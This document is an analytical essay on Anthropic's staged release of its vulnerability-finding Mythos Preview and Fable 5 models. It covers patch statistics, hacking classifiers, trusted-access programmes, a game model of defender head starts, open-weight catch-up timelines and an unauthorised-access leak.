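Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on April 7 that the company would not release Mythos Preview to the public. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

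Project Glasswing gave the model to organisations that could fix such flaws. Anthropic named 11 outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

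By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using Claude Opus 4.6. This is the best example of staged release working as intended, because Mozilla fixed them before the public had access to a comparable Claude model.

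Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers, and publishes the results on a dashboard. Openwall (2026), an open-source security site, quoted the May 22 counts of reports and patches, the last before Fable 5's release. Anthropic (2026) gives the November counts, which include flaws found by other Claude models.

| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
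|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |

The patch rate was somewhat higher for the more serious flaws. By May 22, developers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported, or 14 percent.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low numbers. Most reports were recent, and developers customarily get 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw. Anthropic had probably missed some patches that developers released without announcing them. Developers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

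The first reason no longer explains much. Developers had all received the May reports more than five months before the November count. Even if all 629 patches had been for those 1,596 flaws, they would have covered only 39 percent. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company later stopped counting some duplicate or withdrawn reports, so the real share may be somewhat higher. Developers may also not intend to fix some of the remaining flaws, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the faulty code.

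Anthropic also said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average probably covers only flaws that developers had already patched, so it omits the slowest cases. By November, more than a quarter of the reports had received no acknowledgment from developers.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's experience suggests that it was at least better than Anthropic's previous model. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks, though these test more than the ability to find flaws.

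Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's dashboard with its public list of individual findings about five months into the project. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the list showed only 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the developers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the developers rated only 51.3 percent that way. The headline figures may therefore greatly overstate the number of dangerous flaws awaiting a patch.

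### From Mythos Preview to the public

The unpatched flaws would have mattered more if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview itself to the public. Instead, on June 9 it released Fable 5, which has similar abilities but uses classifiers meant to block hacking. Attackers could exploit the remaining flaws more easily only if they got past those classifiers or had help from another model.

Anthropic used the nine weeks partly to build the classifiers. It had planned to try new safeguards first on an Opus model, whose misuse would be less dangerous, and the public bug bounty tested similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem by moving staff from other teams.

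The decision to release still came quickly. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. A week later, Anthropic called Fable 5's safeguards robust enough for general release. The final tests may have shown this during that week, but the UK institute had not finished its own tests.

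Anthropic compensated with cautious classifiers, which redirected requests to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. The patch that ended the suspension in June tightened the limits on hacking and blocked more ordinary programming, though the limits later became looser.

Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August and released Fable 5.1 on September 1, again in a guarded public version and a less restricted Mythos version. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

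This kind of staging changes what the model can do instead of who can use it. It lets the lab learn from ordinary traffic, which a small group of partners can't provide. A fall in blocked requests shows the model has become more useful, but could also mean the classifier misses more misuse. Anthropic did not publish the biology classifier's miss rate before and after the August change.

### Trusted access and early access for governments

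Trusted access is a stage between a small partnership and a public release. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals apply to use models without some of the safeguards against hacking. On October 6, Anthropic expanded it to three levels of access and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. A similar programme for life scientists loosens the biology safeguards. OpenAI also runs a trusted access programme for cybersecurity.

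Separate programmes for separate fields limit the damage from a bad decision. In June, Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version of Fable 5 with the biology safeguards removed but the hacking safeguards on. Someone who stole a biologist's account would get no extra help with hacking.

Governments also want to see models early. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, President Trump's executive order of June 2 asks companies to provide new models 30 days before general release and divides the testing among several security organisations, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Fable 5 came out a week after the order, too soon to allow the full 30 days. At the end of June, Anthropic promised designated government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards,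 but did not commit to a number of days.

Thirty days should be enough for two or three rounds of finding and fixing weaknesses in safeguards, if each ordinary classifier fix takes up to ten days. That is too short for most software repairs, since developers usually get 90 days just to write a patch.

The public may not learn what the testers find. A few days after the order, officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its evaluations. Government agencies can also use their access for attack as well as defense. The Center for AI Safety cites a Financial Times report that the NSA was using Mythos to carry out cyberattacks.

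### Why defenders need the model first

Giving everyone a better model at the same time may not help defenders, even if it is as useful to them as it is to attackers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a game between a lab, a defender and an attacker. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait for people to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write working attack code, or work backwards from the defender's patch.

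The lab moves first by deciding when each side gets the new model. In each round, the defender and attacker attempt one step, and a better model raises their chance of success. Once the attacker has working code, the damage in each round is

damage = d · (1 − c),

where d is the damage if nobody has installed the patch and c is the share of systems that have installed it.

In this game, a simultaneous release speeds up both sides but leaves the attacker with the shorter route. Withholding the model from everyone gives nobody an advantage. Defenders do best if they get the model first, and the lab weighs the length of that head start against the drawbacks of delaying general release.

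A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much the damage depends on the speed of patching. Suppose defenders have the new model from week 0, an attacker needs three weeks with it to write attack code, d is 100 a week, and another 10 percent of systems install the patch each week after it ships. The table gives the total damage.

| Public release | Patch ships in week 4 | Patch ships in week 12 |
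|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | 650 | 1,450 |
| Week 8 | 60 | 650 |

With a fast patch, the eight-week head start prevents 91 percent of the damage. If the patch ships eight weeks later, total damage is as high as with a fast patch and no head start.

Attackers can act before the public release, although the example assumes they can't. They can use older models, or work backwards from a patch while people are still installing it. Landolt and colleagues include the second route, but they took their estimates of what AI can do from a panel of language models. Their conclusion about the order of access is more convincing than any exact length for the head start.

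### The adaptation buffer

The head start ends when attackers can get the same ability without the lab's permission. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time before that an adaptation buffer. It starts when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous ability, usually from the most advanced models, and ends when the ability is widely available.

Toner argues that reproducing any given level of AI ability gets cheaper over time, even though training the best model gets more expensive every year. She estimates that an ability often moves from a world-class computing cluster to a high-end gaming chip in a couple of years. A government that wanted to keep a given ability away from terrorists forever would have to monitor more and more people and computers, with less and less success. She therefore wants governments to treat any delay as temporary and use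 it to prepare.

Labs can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of an ability, for example by keeping a new model private. They can also test how much their models help people with dangerous tasks, so that they recognise the danger earlier and preparation starts sooner, without delaying anyone's access.

Toner suggests preparations such as helping operators of power grids and water systems improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She describes these as illustrations, since she isn't an expert in either field. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue for reducing the harm an AI ability does at a given level of spread. They see this as a complement to limiting the spread, which becomes harder as more developers build advanced AI.

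The strategy may still fail. Toner warns that the buffer could be too short or the necessary changes too difficult, and that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking.

### How long until open-weight models catch up?

On June 2, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so as early as December 2026. That would give defenders about 8 to 14 months from the start of Project Glasswing in April.

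This forecast comes from one company and covers both closed and open-weight models. The wait for an open-weight equivalent will be longer if the first companies to catch up keep their models private or add good safeguards. It could be only slightly longer if one of them publishes its model's weights immediately, or if someone steals and leaks them.

The lag also depends on the task. Kimi K2.7 comes from a Chinese company that has released earlier Kimi models with open weights. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's tests in June, K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. Restricting Fable 5 therefore gave defenders no head start on flaws that easy to find, only on the harder flaws and attacks that weaker models can't manage.

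At their recent pace, open-source developers would need far longer than 14 months to patch the reported flaws. Between May 22 and November 2, they patched about three a day, while Anthropic reported about 21. At that patching rate, the 4,458 flaws that remained in November would take nearly four years to patch, even if Anthropic reported no more. Outside security firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found.

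Companies fixing their own code can work much faster. Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security tool had used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day. They didn't need to report each flaw to a volunteer and wait for a reply. The figure may include many minor flaws, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, it suggests that open-source projects would benefit more from extra people to review and ship patches than from another month of restricted access.

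### Once the weights are public

Once an open-weight model catches up, nobody can withdraw the ability, but some measures can still make misuse harder. Sites that host AI models can remove versions modified to produce fake nudes or malware, and companies that rent out computing power can ban customers who run them. These measures would mostly stop casual misusers, since a determined one can run a private copy on their own machine.

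Downstream defences work no matter which model an attacker uses. Anthropic recommends requiring a second proof of identity at login, using secure default settings and keeping detailed logs. These measures protect a network even if a patch arrives late. In biology, a company that screens DNA orders can refuse to make part of a dangerous virus without knowing which AI designed it.

Developers of open-weight models have to do most of their own work against misuse before release, because they can't reverse the release afterward. They can give defenders hosted access first, then publish the weights after a fixed period. OpenAI published its GPT-2 detector with the largest model. Publishing the detector helped researchers study fake text, but it also let misusers practise evading detection. Giving platforms a detector a few months before releasing the model would have avoided part of that problem.

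### Rare misuse and small trials

A small trial can miss misuse that is rare but serious. If one user in 100,000 would try to use a model for a major attack, a trial with 10,000 users has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one such person. A public release to 100 million users would include about 1,000. Vetting makes the trial even less representative, because it is meant to keep those people out.

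Hiring experts to attack the model avoids part of this problem, since the lab doesn't have to wait for someone to misuse it. But experts look for what they or the lab have thought of. They would probably find a jailbreak, but they might not predict a trend of using the model to undress strangers in public replies.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends that a neutral board choose who gets early access, which could widen the range of uses tested. The board would also protect testers who might otherwise fear losing access for publishing unflattering results. Early testers would still miss some uses, which is a reason to expand access in several steps, with pauses long enough to examine what each new group does.

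### Leaks

A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on April 7, the first day of its restricted release, and used it regularly afterwards, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They reportedly got in by guessing where the model was located (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems.

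The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking, so this leak may have done no harm. But Bloomberg reported it two weeks after it began, and there is no public date for when Anthropic noticed it or cut it off. A criminal group could have found many flaws in that time.

Anthropic could end that kind of leak by closing the accounts. A leak of the model's files, as happened with Stable Diffusion, would have permanently ended the restricted stage. Restricting access still helps if only a few outsiders get in, because most attackers still don't have the model. Each new partner and vendor adds another way in, so a lab that expands access also needs to get better at detecting unauthorised use.

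### Who gets access first

Early access can also be a commercial advantage. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and several of Anthropic's first partners were among the richest companies in the world. Smaller competitors had to defend themselves with weaker models. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the unauthorised group had the model before CISA did, the US agency that helps organisations resist cyberattacks.

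Starting with large companies makes sense for defence because a fix to a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic also let open-source developers apply, and in June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

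Even so, roughly 200 organisations is a small number compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers that Anthropic thinks will probably need the most advanced tools. It has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects, which would also make the choice of partners less dependent on one company's interests.

Partners also need a reason to act while they have the advantage. Landolt and colleagues cite earlier research on software flaws, which found that deadlines work best when they give a company enough time to write a patch but still put pressure on it. An open-ended stage could encourage delay, while a published end date would give managers a reason to move staff to repairs, provided the lab was willing to extend it for a serious problem.

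### Measuring whether a stage helped

The number of flaws found is a poor measure of safety, because finding a flaw without patching it doesn't make it less dangerous. Better measures would track repairs, safeguards and the alternatives available to attackers.

| Question | Measurement | Public evidence on Mythos and Fable |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders repair their software? | Share of serious flaws with a patch, and share of systems with it installed, on the day of wider release | Patches for open-source projects; no figures for installation |
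| Did the repairs prevent attacks? | Attacks using flaws found during the stage, compared with similar flaws found later | None |
| Did the safeguards improve? | Hours that equally skilled testers need for a jailbreak at the start and end of the stage | Scattered tests with different methods |
| Did the trial find the main weaknesses? | Serious jailbreaks found before release and in the first month after it | Some reports, but no agreed grading |
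| Did access stay restricted? | Number of unauthorised users and the time until the lab removed them | One known leak, with no end date |
| How long was the head start? | Date when an open-weight model passes the same hacking tests | One company's forecast |

Anthropic's list of findings could provide part of this evidence. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash of the details while they are secret and reveals them later. Anyone can then hash the revealed text and check that it matches, so Anthropic can't quietly change a finding or its original severity rating. The mismatch Garrity found shows that someone outside the company should also check which flaws it counts as patched.

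The most important missing figure is the share of users who have installed the patches. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once developers have released a fix, even if hardly anyone has installed it. Software makers that receive update statistics could publish the share of users protected after 7, 30 and 90 days. A lab could then delay the next stage until most users had the most urgent patches, instead of choosing a date in advance.
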